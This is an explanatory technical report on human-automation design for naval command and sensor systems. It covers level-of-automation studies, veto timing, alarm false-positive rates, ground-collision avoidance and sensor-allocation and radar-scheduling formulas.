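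Their presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes two other simulator studies with similar results. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures, although most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed crews. In the other, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators supervised. Experts looked for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and examined 17 probable cases, but the expected loss of performance did not appear.

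Three of the meta-analysis's four authors and a colleague replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). They argue that the nuclear crews never faced an automation failure, which is the situation the effect concerns. A valve in the plant failed, but the procedure software kept working throughout, and it would be no surprise if better software helped a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also object that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, not whether they knew the readings themselves, such as whether a valve was open.

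They also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the crews' own ratings. With more automation, operators reported more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop, and Jamieson and Skraaning count this result in their slides as support for the lumberjack effect.

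The objection about the valve is the most damaging. The procedure software never failed, so the experiment cannot show how well crews recover when it does. The crews showed no sign that automated procedures made them worse at handling faults in the plant, which is some evidence on a separate question that matters to designers.

### Why the results may differ

Each of the three experiments involved a different kind of failure. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the automation itself failed. In the MIT study, the software worked as designed but followed a plan that headquarters had since changed. In the nuclear study, the automation worked but the equipment it helped to manage broke down. On the patrol ship, the equivalents would be camera software that freezes, camera software that keeps following a boat the captain has said to ignore, and a camera whose motor jams. More automation could easily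 make the first problem worse and the third easier to handle.

Expertise may also matter. A licensed operator knows the plant well enough to work out what happened after a lapse of attention, but a student with two hours of training may not. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that using professional participants changed the pattern, but they had too few such studies to be confident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks. It then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator and reported that the results further validated the earlier findings. Novices can therefore stand in for operators in some studies, but perhaps not in studies of recovery from failed automation.

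Realistic work also differs from laboratory tasks in ways that make "more automation" hard to define. Real operators have colleagues, alarms and written procedures, any of which may draw a distracted operator's attention back to the system. In another simulator study, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to score how automated six realistic scenarios were by measuring how often and for how long the plant's automatic devices had acted, but they could produce almost any ranking by changing the formula.

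Another possible cause is how people use the time that automation frees. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* found that situation awareness was worse than in manual driving when drivers turned to other tasks. An operator on the patrol ship may end up better informed than before if they use the spare time to study the radar picture, but not if they use it to write reports. For partly automated cars, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on both workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

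Small samples make these results harder to interpret. An experiment with three people per level, or eight crews in total, can detect only large effects, so "no significant difference" often means that the sample was too small to show one. A better test would measure the routine work of the same professional crews at several levels of automation, then make the automation fail on some runs and the equipment on others.

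### Improving the display instead

A designer can also try to improve awareness without changing the level of automation. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 18 students and researchers monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on the one being monitored, and participants had to report how many there were, where they came from and in what order. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated to indicate each hazard's position, or both, and the level of automation stayed the same throughout.

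| Average rating | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Situation awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The vest significantly raised awareness ratings, with or without the cameras, and did not significantly change workload. Monitoring the drone was harder than monitoring the car, probably in part because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, compared with eight positions on one plane around the car.

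These are participants' ratings of their own awareness, however, and the results do not include how many hazards they identified correctly. The awareness score adds ratings of understanding and available attention and subtracts a rating of how demanding the situation was. With cameras only, the drone scored 5.3 points lower than the car. Higher demand ratings lowered the score by 5.6 points and poorer understanding by 2.1, while greater attention to the task raised it by 2.4. Much of the apparent loss of awareness therefore reflects how demanding participants found the task. The vest looks promising for operators whose vision is already occupied, but no participant had to take over from an automated system.

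Slides by NASA recommend transparency, meaning showing operators what the automation is doing and why, to reduce the problems that follow a failure. Onnasch and colleagues found no effect of display design in their 18 studies, but cautioned that they had too little data to rule one out.

### What a designer can infer

A designer can expect more automation to improve routine performance on most tasks. It is less certain to reduce the operator's workload, so trials should check whether it does. The designer should also assume that more automation will make operators worse at recovering when it fails, unless trials with trained operators show otherwise. This assumption may be too pessimistic for professional crews, but wrongly assuming that they will recover well could do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

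On the patrol ship, a designer can calculate how many pointless picks would cancel the benefit of a higher level. Moving the camera from level 5 to level 6 saves the operator the 2 seconds it takes to approve each look. But at level 6 the operator spends 10 seconds judging a silhouette whenever the software picks a pointless track, which the operator could have rejected at level 5. Counting only the operator's time, level 6 is better if fewer than one pick in five is pointless. This calculation leaves out the effect that Endsley and Kiris studied. If the software stops working, an operator who has not been approving its choices may take longer to start choosing again. The designer can measure that delay by switching the software off without warning during a trial.

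The possible boundary between analysing information and choosing actions also affects the earlier choices for the patrol ship. Identification at level 4 is on the safer side, because the software suggests a label and the operator still decides what to do about the track. Response at level 5 is on the other side, because the software chooses the action. The operator has the authority to refuse, but approving an action may not keep an operator as ready as choosing one. Since there is little evidence for the boundary, this is a reason to test the design rather than reject it. A test could compare crews who approve a recommended response with crews who choose from a short list, then remove the software from both and see which crews cope better.

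## Designing automation that acts on its own and warns the operator

A crew that must approve every action can complete only as many as it has time to approve. The patrol ship's operator soon reaches that limit when workload is high, so the designer may have to let the software do some of the work without approval. To keep control of that work, the operator needs to know what the software is about to do early enough to stop it.

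### Two assessments of every track

In the Dutch naval design that de Greef and Arciszewski describe, the operator and the software both do the same task, whereas most designs assign each task to one or the other. The software determines the type and identity of every track, whether or not the operator is dealing with it, and stores its results separately from the operator's. It then compares the two. For example, if the operator labels a boat neutral, and a quarter of an hour later the boat turns towards the ship and speeds up, the software changes its own label to suspect and signals that the two labels now differ.

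In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski (2007) explain that the software limits the number of signals by not alerting the operator to a track that the operator has already labelled hostile. The operator answers a signal by entering an opinion, and the software then need not repeat the signal until it has new evidence.

The operator's and the software's assessments can agree and both be wrong, because they depend on the same sensors. If the radar swaps two tracks, both may attach the wrong label. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had an unreported identification fault when it shot down a friendly fighter in 2024. The two labels also match when an operator copies the software's with one key press, without checking anything. A designer could have the system record whether the operator entered a label before or after looking at the software's, and count only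 labels entered before as a second assessment.

The design has four levels of automation:

| Level | What the software does | Who does the task | Nearest level on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its assessment when the operator asks | Operator | 4 |
| CONSENT | Also signals when its assessment differs from the operator's | Operator | 4, plus a warning |
| VETO | Acts on its own assessment and alerts the operator, who can intervene | Software | 6 or 7 |
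| SYSTEM | Acts on its own assessment without alerting the operator | Software | 8 to 10 |

The names CONSENT and VETO can be misleading. The software in CONSENT only points out a disagreement, so this is not management by consent. VETO could mean level 6 or level 7, depending on whether the alert comes before or after the action. The timing hardly matters for a label, which the operator can change back, but it matters for a missile, because an operator alerted after the launch can no longer veto it.

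A crew can set these levels separately for each task and each group of tracks. For example, the software might identify airliners that keep to their air lanes, while the operator identifies everything heading for the ship. The software can also take over more tracks when workload rises, which eight naval officers tried out in *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) adds working agreements, in which users set lower and upper bounds on the automation beforehand to stop it from taking over too much. A captain could let identification rise as far as VETO, for instance, but keep the use of weapons at CONSENT.

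### Safety nets for tracks that nobody has handled

An operator with a manageable workload can still fail to deal with a track because they are busy with another, have dismissed it as harmless, or are putting off a decision with serious consequences. For such cases, de Greef and Arciszewski add safety nets, separate processes that shift a task to the machine when a track reaches a critical range and nobody has dealt with it. One range applies to tracks the crew has not identified, and another to hostile missiles it has not engaged. A weapon's minimum range, inside which the weapon no longer works, can serve as a third.

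The range is used as a measure of the time left to act, but that time also depends on speed. A missile at 600 knots covers 10 nautical miles in 1 minute and an aircraft at 340 knots in 1 minute 46 seconds, while a boat at 30 knots needs 20 minutes. A single fixed range would trigger far too early for the boat or too late for the missile. It is safer to start from the time the crew and equipment need, and have the software calculate the range for each track from its speed towards the ship.

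Automatic safety nets can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose an unidentified aircraft crosses the identification range and the software labels it hostile. A minute later the aircraft crosses the engagement range, where the software finds a hostile track that nobody has engaged. If both nets act automatically, the system launches a missile at an aircraft the operator overlooked, without any human decision. The designer can prevent this by having the engagement net sound an alarm instead of firing when no person has confirmed the hostile label.

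### Waiting for approval or for a veto

Management by consent and management by exception give the same result whenever the operator answers in time. They differ when no answer comes, and a designer can compare them on those cases alone. Let p be the probability that the machine's proposal is right, M the harm of failing to act when action was right, and W the harm of acting when it was wrong. Under consent, an unanswered proposal causes an expected harm of p × M. Under exception it causes (1 − p) × W. Exception is the better choice if

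M / W > (1 − p) / p.

If the software is right 98 per cent of the time, management by exception is better unless a wrong action is about 49 times as harmful as a missed one. Pointing a camera easily passes that test, because a wrong look does little harm. Firing on an aircraft may not, even with software that is nearly always right, because the aircraft could be an airliner.

The choice also affects how people work, which the formula leaves out. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer consent, except when there is almost no time, because it requires operators to stay engaged, which should reduce automation bias. They draw on earlier research and report no experiment of their own.

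Consent does not guarantee engagement, because an operator can approve one proposal after another without reading them. Cowen and Williams would display the steps behind each proposal and have the operator criticise it or try out alternatives, but this takes time that a busy operator lacks.

Under the FAA standard discussed earlier, users should be able to override automation unless they do not have enough time to decide. To apply that rule, a designer has to know how long users need to decide.

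### How long a veto takes

Suppose the software announces that it will fire on a track and that the operator has 40 seconds to stop it. The operator needs 10 seconds to notice the announcement, 12 to understand it, 8 to decide, and 5 to find and press the right control. That takes 35 seconds in total, which leaves 5 to spare.

Suppose the software announces a second action at the same moment. The operator spends 35 seconds on the first, then turns to the second and answers it at 70 seconds, which is 30 seconds too late. This operator can therefore stop only one of the two actions, even if the display shows a countdown and a stop button for each and the contract specifies that a human can stop every engagement.

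Handling the two announcements partly together does not fix the design. If the operator notices both at once, the second answer comes after 60 seconds instead of 70, which is still too late. To meet the deadline, the operator would have to spend 30 of the 35 seconds on work common to both announcements, leaving 5 seconds for everything specific to the second target. If the operator handles them separately, the announcements have to come at least 30 seconds apart.

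Some evidence suggests that 35 seconds is realistic. De Greef and Arciszewski timed a Dutch warfare officer in three simulated scenarios and found that he or she took an average of 32.9 seconds to acknowledge a signal. They added the standard error of 3 seconds to set a threshold of 35.9 seconds, above which the officer would count as needing help. In one scenario, 7 of the 21 responses took longer. These times are only a rough guide, because they may include waiting while the officer did something else, and because acknowledging a signal is not the same as vetoing a weapon.

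They also show why a designer should not base the length of a veto window on the average response time. A standard error measures how uncertain that average is and is little guide to how slow a single response may be. It would be better to require a window long enough for, say, 95 per cent of the vetoes in a realistic trial where several tracks compete for the operator's attention.

Signals can also arrive close together. In the chart of those 21 responses, the last five fall within seven seconds. If the times mark when signals arrived, the officer faced five at once. If they mark when the officer answered, the officer cleared five in a row, one every second or two. That pace may be fine for assigning labels but would be worrying for using weapons.

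Announcing actions earlier gives the operator more time but leaves the software with less evidence. For an aircraft approaching at 340 knots, an extra 30 seconds means deciding while it is 2.8 nautical miles further away, when its behaviour may still be ambiguous. A second operator would help if the two had agreed who answers which warning. The software could also run only one countdown at a time for each operator. Any further action would follow a default the crew had chosen beforehand, such as holding fire against aircraft but not against missiles, so the crew would at least know which actions it could not veto.

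### Why most warnings about rare threats are false

Every false warning uses up some of the same 35 seconds, and when threats are rare, even good software produces mostly false warnings. Suppose a coastal station follows 1,000 tracks, of which 2 are threats. Its software detects 99 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless tracks. On average, it will produce 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 true warnings and 998 × 0.02 = 19.96 false ones, so about 2 in 22 warnings will be real.

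Better detection would hardly help, because even with 100 per cent detection the station would get 20 false warnings for every 2 true ones. For half of its warnings to be true, the software would have to flag only 0.2 per cent of harmless tracks, a tenth of its present rate.

With a camera like the patrol ship's, checking all 22 warnings at 20 seconds each takes 7 minutes 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent on harmless tracks. The Dutch comparison of assessments lowers the proportion of true warnings because it sensibly omits threats the crew has already labelled hostile. If the crew has labelled one of the threats, only 1 of the remaining 21 warnings is true.

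These figures also affect the choice between consent and exception. If 9 per cent of warnings are true and the software acts on each one that nobody answers, exception is the better rule only if a missed threat is at least about ten times as harmful as an attack on a harmless track. Few navies would accept that ratio when the harmless track could be an airliner.

People notice when warnings are usually false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. An operator at the coastal station who behaved the same way would answer 2 of the 22 warnings, and there would be an 82 per cent chance that neither was a real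 threat. Trained crews with more at stake would probably answer more often, but they would still have a reason to delay answering the next warning.

An operator who has found even one threat that the software failed to flag may start checking unflagged tracks as well, although only about one in 49,000 of these at the coastal station is a threat. The station has 978 unflagged tracks, and looking at each one once would take the camera almost five and a half hours.

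Researchers use "compliance" for a person's response to warnings and "reliance" for a person's trust in the system when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested both with 32 students who did a tracking task while an imperfect aid monitored a second system for faults. An aid that tended to miss faults mainly reduced reliance. One that gave false alarms reduced both and did more harm to overall performance. This is an argument against setting a warning system to flag everything that might matter, although missing a missile has far worse consequences than missing a fault in a laboratory task.

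A designer can raise the threshold at which the software warns, grade the warnings by urgency or group related ones. The figures below show the effect of these changes at the coastal station, assuming that a higher threshold cuts the detection rate to 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, and that the 20 harmless tracks move in four groups of five.

| Design | Threats flagged, of 2 | Harmless tracks flagged | Alarms that interrupt the operator | Main weakness |
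|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 20 | 22 | Most alarms are false |
| Higher threshold | 1.80 | 5 | 7 | Misses ten times as many threats |
| Graded: a quiet mark at the old threshold, an alarm at the higher one | 1.98 | 20 | 7 | Somebody has to look at the quiet marks |
| Grouped: one alarm for each group | 1.98 | 20 | 6 | A threat can hide in a harmless group |

Graded warnings look best here if the operator has quiet moments to check the marks. Otherwise, they work like the higher threshold. Grouping suits warnings with a common cause, such as a fishing fleet or a faulty receiver, but the operator needs to be able to open a group, and the software should remove from the group any boat that starts to behave differently from the rest.

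Pilots already use graded warnings. In helicopter trials described by NASA (2023), a collision-avoidance system first announced "Traffic, Traffic", meaning that pilots should look for another aircraft but not manoeuvre. If the danger grew, it gave an instruction such as "Climb, Climb", and pilots were expected to manoeuvre within 5 seconds. They can respond much faster than 35 seconds because they have almost nothing to work out. Such an instruction would therefore be a poor model for a veto, where the operator has to judge whether the machine is right.

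The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rule for large aircraft, *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, adds requirements that would also suit a ship. Warnings must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and crews must generally be able to acknowledge and silence them. The FAA standard adds that automation should not interrupt people at critical moments or under high workload. Because a veto countdown, unlike a quiet mark, cannot wait for a better moment, designers have to ensure that few actions need one.

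### What to put in a warning

An operator with 35 seconds to decide has no time to search other screens, so the announcement needs to include the relevant facts. On the patrol ship, it might read: "Decoys launch at 14:32:40. Track 27 closing at 340 knots, no answer to two radio calls. Red key cancels until 14:32:35. Camera unavailable."

The warning states the action, the reason for it, the deadline, how to stop it, and the condition of the sensors. The FAA standard calls for most of this in general terms, including the automation's mode and intent and notice of any failure or degradation. It describes automation with poor feedback as "silent" and warns that it can surprise users.

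The reason should be evidence that the operator can check. The operator can't check "threat probability 94 per cent", but on reading "no answer to two radio calls", someone may remember that the radio operator was on the wrong frequency. The deadline should be the last moment at which a veto still works. In the example, that is 5 seconds before the launch, because the launcher needs time to cancel. A countdown to the launch would overstate the time available.

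Operators should be able to stop the action with one control that is always in the same place, and the display should confirm that the veto worked. They may also try to stop it in other ways, as participants in the MIT drone study often did. For example, relabeling track 27 as friendly during the countdown should also cancel the launch.

Designers most easily forget to tell the operator about the condition of the sensors. An error may come from bad data or from the program that combines the data, and under the FAA standard, users should be able to tell which. The standard's example is software that predicts conflicts between aircraft from two kinds of radar, where either radar or the algorithm could be at fault. Similarly, a "Camera unavailable" message changes what the operator should conclude when there is no visual sign of weapons.

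Automation can hide a worsening problem by compensating for it. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat whose propeller has picked up seaweed. The software adds engine power to keep the boat on schedule, so the problem is not apparent until the engine reaches its limit and the boat suddenly falls behind. They want the display to show how fast the software's corrections are growing and in which direction, so that the supervisor learns of the problem in time to deal with it. On the patrol ship, the display should likewise show when a radar has to repeat more and more of its measurements to hold a track, before the track disappears.

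### Acting at the last moment: ground-collision avoidance

Operators cannot always respond to a warning. A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness, become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Defence Blog, the pilot does not have to do anything but can override the system.

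The system's requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. According to the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to the system, the software does nothing if it cannot determine whether the danger is real or whether a manoeuvre would help. Unnecessary pull-ups could distract or disorient pilots, and too many might lead them to switch the system off and lose its protection.

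Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the early test team let them override the system at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. An unconscious pilot cannot use an override, and a disoriented pilot may use it to overrule the only correct reading of where the ground is.

DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 under control flew into the ground, with 24 deaths in total. Auto GCAS prevents accidents of this kind. The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Two others died in similar F-16 crashes in the same period, when the refit had only just begun. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes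 a later case, in which the system saved a trainee from an allied country who had passed out from g-forces. The trainee afterwards met the test squadron.

Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reports in *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. A company executive repeated those figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

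This is a strong record, because without the system most of those aircraft would very probably have crashed. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths, but 12 saves are too few to confirm that figure. Counts of saves also leave out unnecessary pull-ups, which would show how well the system meets the two requirements that rank above preventing collisions.

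The task suits full automation unusually well. Pilots almost never intend to fly into the ground, so the software does not have to guess at their intentions, and the terrain is fixed and mapped. The system waits until the last moment so that the pilot can pull up first, which removes most of the situations in which it might act needlessly. If it still does, the pilot regains control within seconds. In terms of the earlier formula, p is close to 1 and M is far greater than W.

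A ship defending itself against aircraft has few of these advantages. The aircraft may be an airliner, waiting does not always reveal its intentions, and the crew cannot recall a missile after firing it. The closest match on board is defence against incoming missiles, because their speed and path leave less doubt about what they are. The USS Carney had between 9 and 20 seconds to deal with a ballistic missile, so a 35-second veto period would have been too long. The crew has to control an automatic response to such a threat in advance, by deciding whether to switch it on, in which sector and against what kinds of track. The most useful warning then comes before any missile arrives, for instance when an airliner enters the sector while the automatic mode is on.

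## How software allocates sensors

Before software can suggest a good contact for the patrol ship's camera to track next, it has to work out which contacts the crew knows too little about and what information each sensor could add.

The naval sensor manager that van Valkenburg-van Haarst and colleagues designed allocates sensors in three stages. It creates a task when uncertainty about an object makes the object's risk uncertain, assigns the task to a sensor, and tunes the sensor for that task. The 2008 paper describes a concept and reports no trial, but its formulas are simple enough to work through by hand.

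### Creating a task

Every object in the operational picture has attributes such as position, speed and type. For each attribute the system holds an estimate, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. With three attributes, the object's risk is

R = f(μ₁, μ₂, μ₃).

The function f depends on the mission. In the Dutch project, risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the severity of the harm (van Norden, 2010, *Sensing what matters*). The probability depends on linked conditions, such as whether the contact carries a weapon and whether the ship is within that weapon's range.

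The software then tests how far the risk would move if one estimate were wrong. It raises the first attribute by its uncertainty and leaves the others alone:

c₁ = f(μ₁ + σ₁, μ₂, μ₃) − R.

It does the same for the other attributes and combines the results into the uncertainty of the risk:

σᵣ = √(c₁² + c₂² + c₃²).

If one of these contributions, or the uncertainty of the attribute itself, exceeds a threshold that the users have set, the software creates a task to reduce it. The task specifies the kind of observation, the area to look in, how far the uncertainty has to fall, a deadline and a priority, Φ:

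Φ = R + σᵣ.

The priority is roughly the risk the object would pose if the doubtful facts turned out badly. A threshold on the contributions alone lets the software ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect the risk. For example, a boat's speed may be uncertain by 10 knots, but if the boat would be harmless at either speed, nobody needs to measure its speed again.

The formula for c₁ can miss a risk because it changes each attribute in only one direction. Suppose a contact is 12 nautical miles away, give or take 3, and carries a missile with a range of 10. If the formula uses only the 15-mile value, where the risk is no higher than at 12, distance could contribute zero, even though the contact could fire from 9 miles. Van Norden's later version sets the priority to the maximum risk that the uncertainties allow, which solves the problem if the software checks both directions.

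Type is a category, such as "fishing boat", so the software can't add an uncertainty to it as it would to a number. It has to calculate the risk for each type the contact might be. Van Norden expected type to be the largest source of uncertainty in most risk estimates, and had the system request an observation when two ways of classifying a contact gave different results.

The same scheme also handles searching. Before the mission, the crew adds the objects it expects to meet to the operational picture, for example a fast patrol boat somewhere in a marked area. Nobody has detected the boat yet, so its position is very uncertain, and the software creates search tasks for it. The crew can then direct the search by describing the threat instead of adjusting the radar, but the quality of the search depends on how accurate the crew's expectations are.

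### Two contacts and one camera

In this invented example, two contacts need the patrol ship's camera. Risk runs from 0 to 1.

| | Contact A | Contact B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, R | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Contribution of speed | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Contribution of course | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Contribution of type | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Combined uncertainty, σᵣ | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Priority, Φ | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Contact B gets the camera first, although A currently looks more dangerous. B needs a camera more than another radar measurement because uncertainty about its type accounts for nearly three quarters of the squared uncertainty.

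Now suppose B answers a radio call and gives a plausible name, which cuts the contribution of type from 0.30 to 0.20. The combined uncertainty falls to √(0.10² + 0.15² + 0.20²), or 0.27, and B's priority falls to 0.67. The camera goes to A first. (B's risk would probably fall as well, which would widen the gap.)

In both cases the gap is 0.05 or less, which is probably smaller than the error in any risk function a navy could write. A display that only ranks A above B would hide how close they are. A better display would show that the two are nearly tied and which fact decided the order, because the operator may know more about that fact, such as whether the voice on the radio sounded right.

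A contact can also have a high priority even when a look would reveal little. A third contact with a risk of 0.85 and an uncertainty of 0.08 would score 0.93 and rank ahead of the other two, even though the camera could hardly change what the crew believes about it. Only the threshold for creating tasks guards against this, so its value is important.

### Assigning the task to a sensor

In the second stage, the software scores each sensor for each type of task. With simplified symbols, the score is

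E = a × b × Σ (q/ξ × P × w × Φ),

where the sum runs over all waiting tasks of that type. For each task, q is the accuracy the sensor can achieve, ξ is the reduction in uncertainty that the task requires, P is the probability that the sensor will detect the object, w is a weight for urgency and Φ is the priority from the first stage. If two sensors can do the task, the one with the higher score gets it.

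The operator controls the two terms in front of the sum. The authorisation, a, is 1 if the operator allows the software to use the sensor and 0 if not, with values in between for a sensor that is working badly. The bias, b, expresses the operator's preference and can also disable one of a sensor's functions, for instance during maintenance. The original notation lets the bias vary with the user and the type of task but not with the sensor. Taken literally, this would multiply every sensor's score by the same number and leave the sensors' ranking unchanged, so each sensor needs its own bias.

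The next table shows scores for two sensors that could classify contact B, again with invented numbers. For simplicity, this is the only task waiting and w is 1.

| | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy relative to the need, q/ξ | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Probability of detection, P | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Priority, Φ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score with a and b both 1 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Score if the operator halves the camera's bias | 0.18 | 0.21 |
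| Score if the operator withdraws the camera | 0 | 0.21 |

The software assigns the task to the camera unless the operator intervenes. Halving the camera's bias is enough to switch the task to the radar, which can distinguish a ship from an aircraft by its movement but is poor at identifying the type of ship. An operator who lowered the bias in morning haze and forgot to restore it would get worse classifications all afternoon, so the display should show any setting that is not at its normal value.

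The urgency weight also needs care. According to the paper's explanation, a task should count for more as its deadline approaches, which suggests

w = 1 / (deadline − present time − time the sensor needs),

with w dropping to 0 once the sensor can no longer finish in time. The printed formula appears to have the denominator the other way round, which would make the weight negative until the deadline. Even the corrected version behaves oddly. A task with a priority of 0.30 and 5 seconds to spare scores 0.06, while one with a priority of 0.75 and 20 seconds to spare scores 0.04. A slower sensor has less time to spare and so gets a higher weight for the same task. And when no time is left to spare, the formula divides by zero. A designer who wants to use it should cap the weight, calculate it in the same way for every sensor, and tell the operator when a task drops out because its deadline has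 become impossible.

### Tuning the sensor

Tuning a camera is easy because the software only has to turn it towards the contact and zoom according to the distance. A radar needs a waveform, a pulse rate and frequencies that suit the target and the weather, and the 2008 design relies on existing algorithms to choose them. In *Naval Network-Centric Sensor Resource Management*, Johnson and Green (2002) distinguish this "micro" management of how a particular sensor does its task from "macro" management, which determines what tasks the sensors should do. They would leave micro management inside each sensor. The distinction is useful when choosing levels of automation, because a crew can keep control of the tasks without setting pulse rates.

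The software has to predict how well each sensor will perform, using models of the sensor, the object being observed and the surroundings. If a measurement reduces uncertainty by less than predicted, van Norden suggests treating this as a sign that the sensor has deteriorated and alerting the maintenance crew.

If a sensor fails, the software reassigns its tasks to other sensors, most of them less suitable. If there is no longer time for every task, the software drops those for the objects with the lowest risk.

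### Why software settles for a good allocation

Allocating sensors is hard because looks take different lengths of time, have different deadlines and need the same sensors, so the value of one choice depends on the others. One camera could visit 34 waiting tracks in about 3 × 10³⁸ different orders, but that number alone does not make the problem hard, since a computer can sort 34 tracks by priority almost instantly.

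Suppose the camera has 40 seconds left. One task has a priority of 0.75 and takes 30 seconds, while two others have priorities of 0.70 and 0.60 and take 20 seconds each. Software that always chooses the highest-priority task first completes only that task and leaves the last 10 seconds unused. If it skipped that task, it could complete the other two, with a combined priority of 1.30.

With three tasks, a program can check every combination, but there are soon too many to check as tasks and sensors are added. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* gives the number of ways to divide a radar's time as Lᴺ, where each of N targets can receive any of L amounts of time. With ten possible amounts, there are 100,000 combinations for 5 targets and 10³⁴ for 34.

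Van Valkenburg-van Haarst and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for a single multifunction radar. This means no known method is guaranteed to find the best allocation in every case without the computing time becoming impractically long as the number of tasks grows. Many individual cases may still be easy to solve.

Designers therefore use heuristics, which find a good answer quickly but don't guarantee the best one. The 2008 design uses fuzzy Lyapunov scheduling, which sorts waiting tasks into a queue for each type and uses the effectiveness scores to assign sensors to queues. Its designers preferred this method because it performed well for the computing time it needed. They also considered evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidate schedules and keep the better ones. *QoS based resource management for concurrent operation using MCTS* (2025)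 instead searches a tree of possible settings for the radar's tasks, looking for the highest total utility within limits such as bandwidth and power.

Another option is to calculate good allocations for a set of scenarios before the mission. The Dutch paper calls these allocations doctrines. During the mission, the crew can see which doctrine is active and change it. A program that searches freely for allocations can handle situations nobody prepared for, but its choices are much harder to explain to the crew.

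Some heuristics run very quickly and even find the best answer to certain narrow kinds of problem. But de Groot, Krasnov and Yarovoy (2016) warn that it is hard to confirm that a heuristic's answers are the best possible, especially when conditions are likely to change. A tester can at least compare a heuristic with the exact answer on small cases, then check how its performance changes as the number of tasks grows.

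### Scheduling a radar look by look

An operator can take part in every choice about the camera, but not in every choice about a modern radar, which steers its beam electronically and can switch direction almost at once. *Fast Resource Management Algorithm for Passive Surveillance Systems* (2025) reports that radar tasks last tens of milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds per look, a radar makes 20 looks a second, or 40 in the 2 seconds an operator needs to approve a camera movement.

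Even software has little time to compute a schedule at this speed, so most radar schedulers use very simple rules, such as running the task with the highest priority or the earliest deadline first.

Older radar schedulers emptied the highest-priority queue before starting the next, so searches could go undone when the radar was busy. *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Resource Management* (Smouse, Liu and Sylvester, 2020) describes a newer scheduler that separates fixed tasks from flexible ones. Fixed tasks, such as updating a track, have a requested time with a little slack on either side. Flexible tasks, such as searching a volume of sky, only have to complete a pattern of looks at a certain rate.

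The software measures how far each search has fallen behind. Suppose a pattern contains 3.2 seconds of looks and should repeat every 8 seconds. After 4 seconds, the radar should have completed half of it, or 1.6 seconds of looks. If it has completed 1.4, the search is 0.2 seconds behind. The scheduler then works as follows:

1. Choose the next fixed task.
2. Calculate how far behind each search is.
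3. Fill the time before the fixed task with search looks, starting with the search that is furthest behind.
4. Move the fixed task earlier, within its slack, to close any gap that remains.

A less important fixed task may go first if it can finish before the more important one has to start. If there isn't time for both, the less important one goes back to the part of the software that requested it. An urgent task with no slack can interrupt the schedule.

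People still shape the result by setting the slack, the priorities and the desired time for each search. Smouse and colleagues note that the scheduler's performance depends on these inputs, and that a heavy load may require changing them. On the patrol ship, an operator can decide to let the search astern take 12 seconds instead of 8, but someone has to make that decision before the radar is overloaded or give the software a rule for it.

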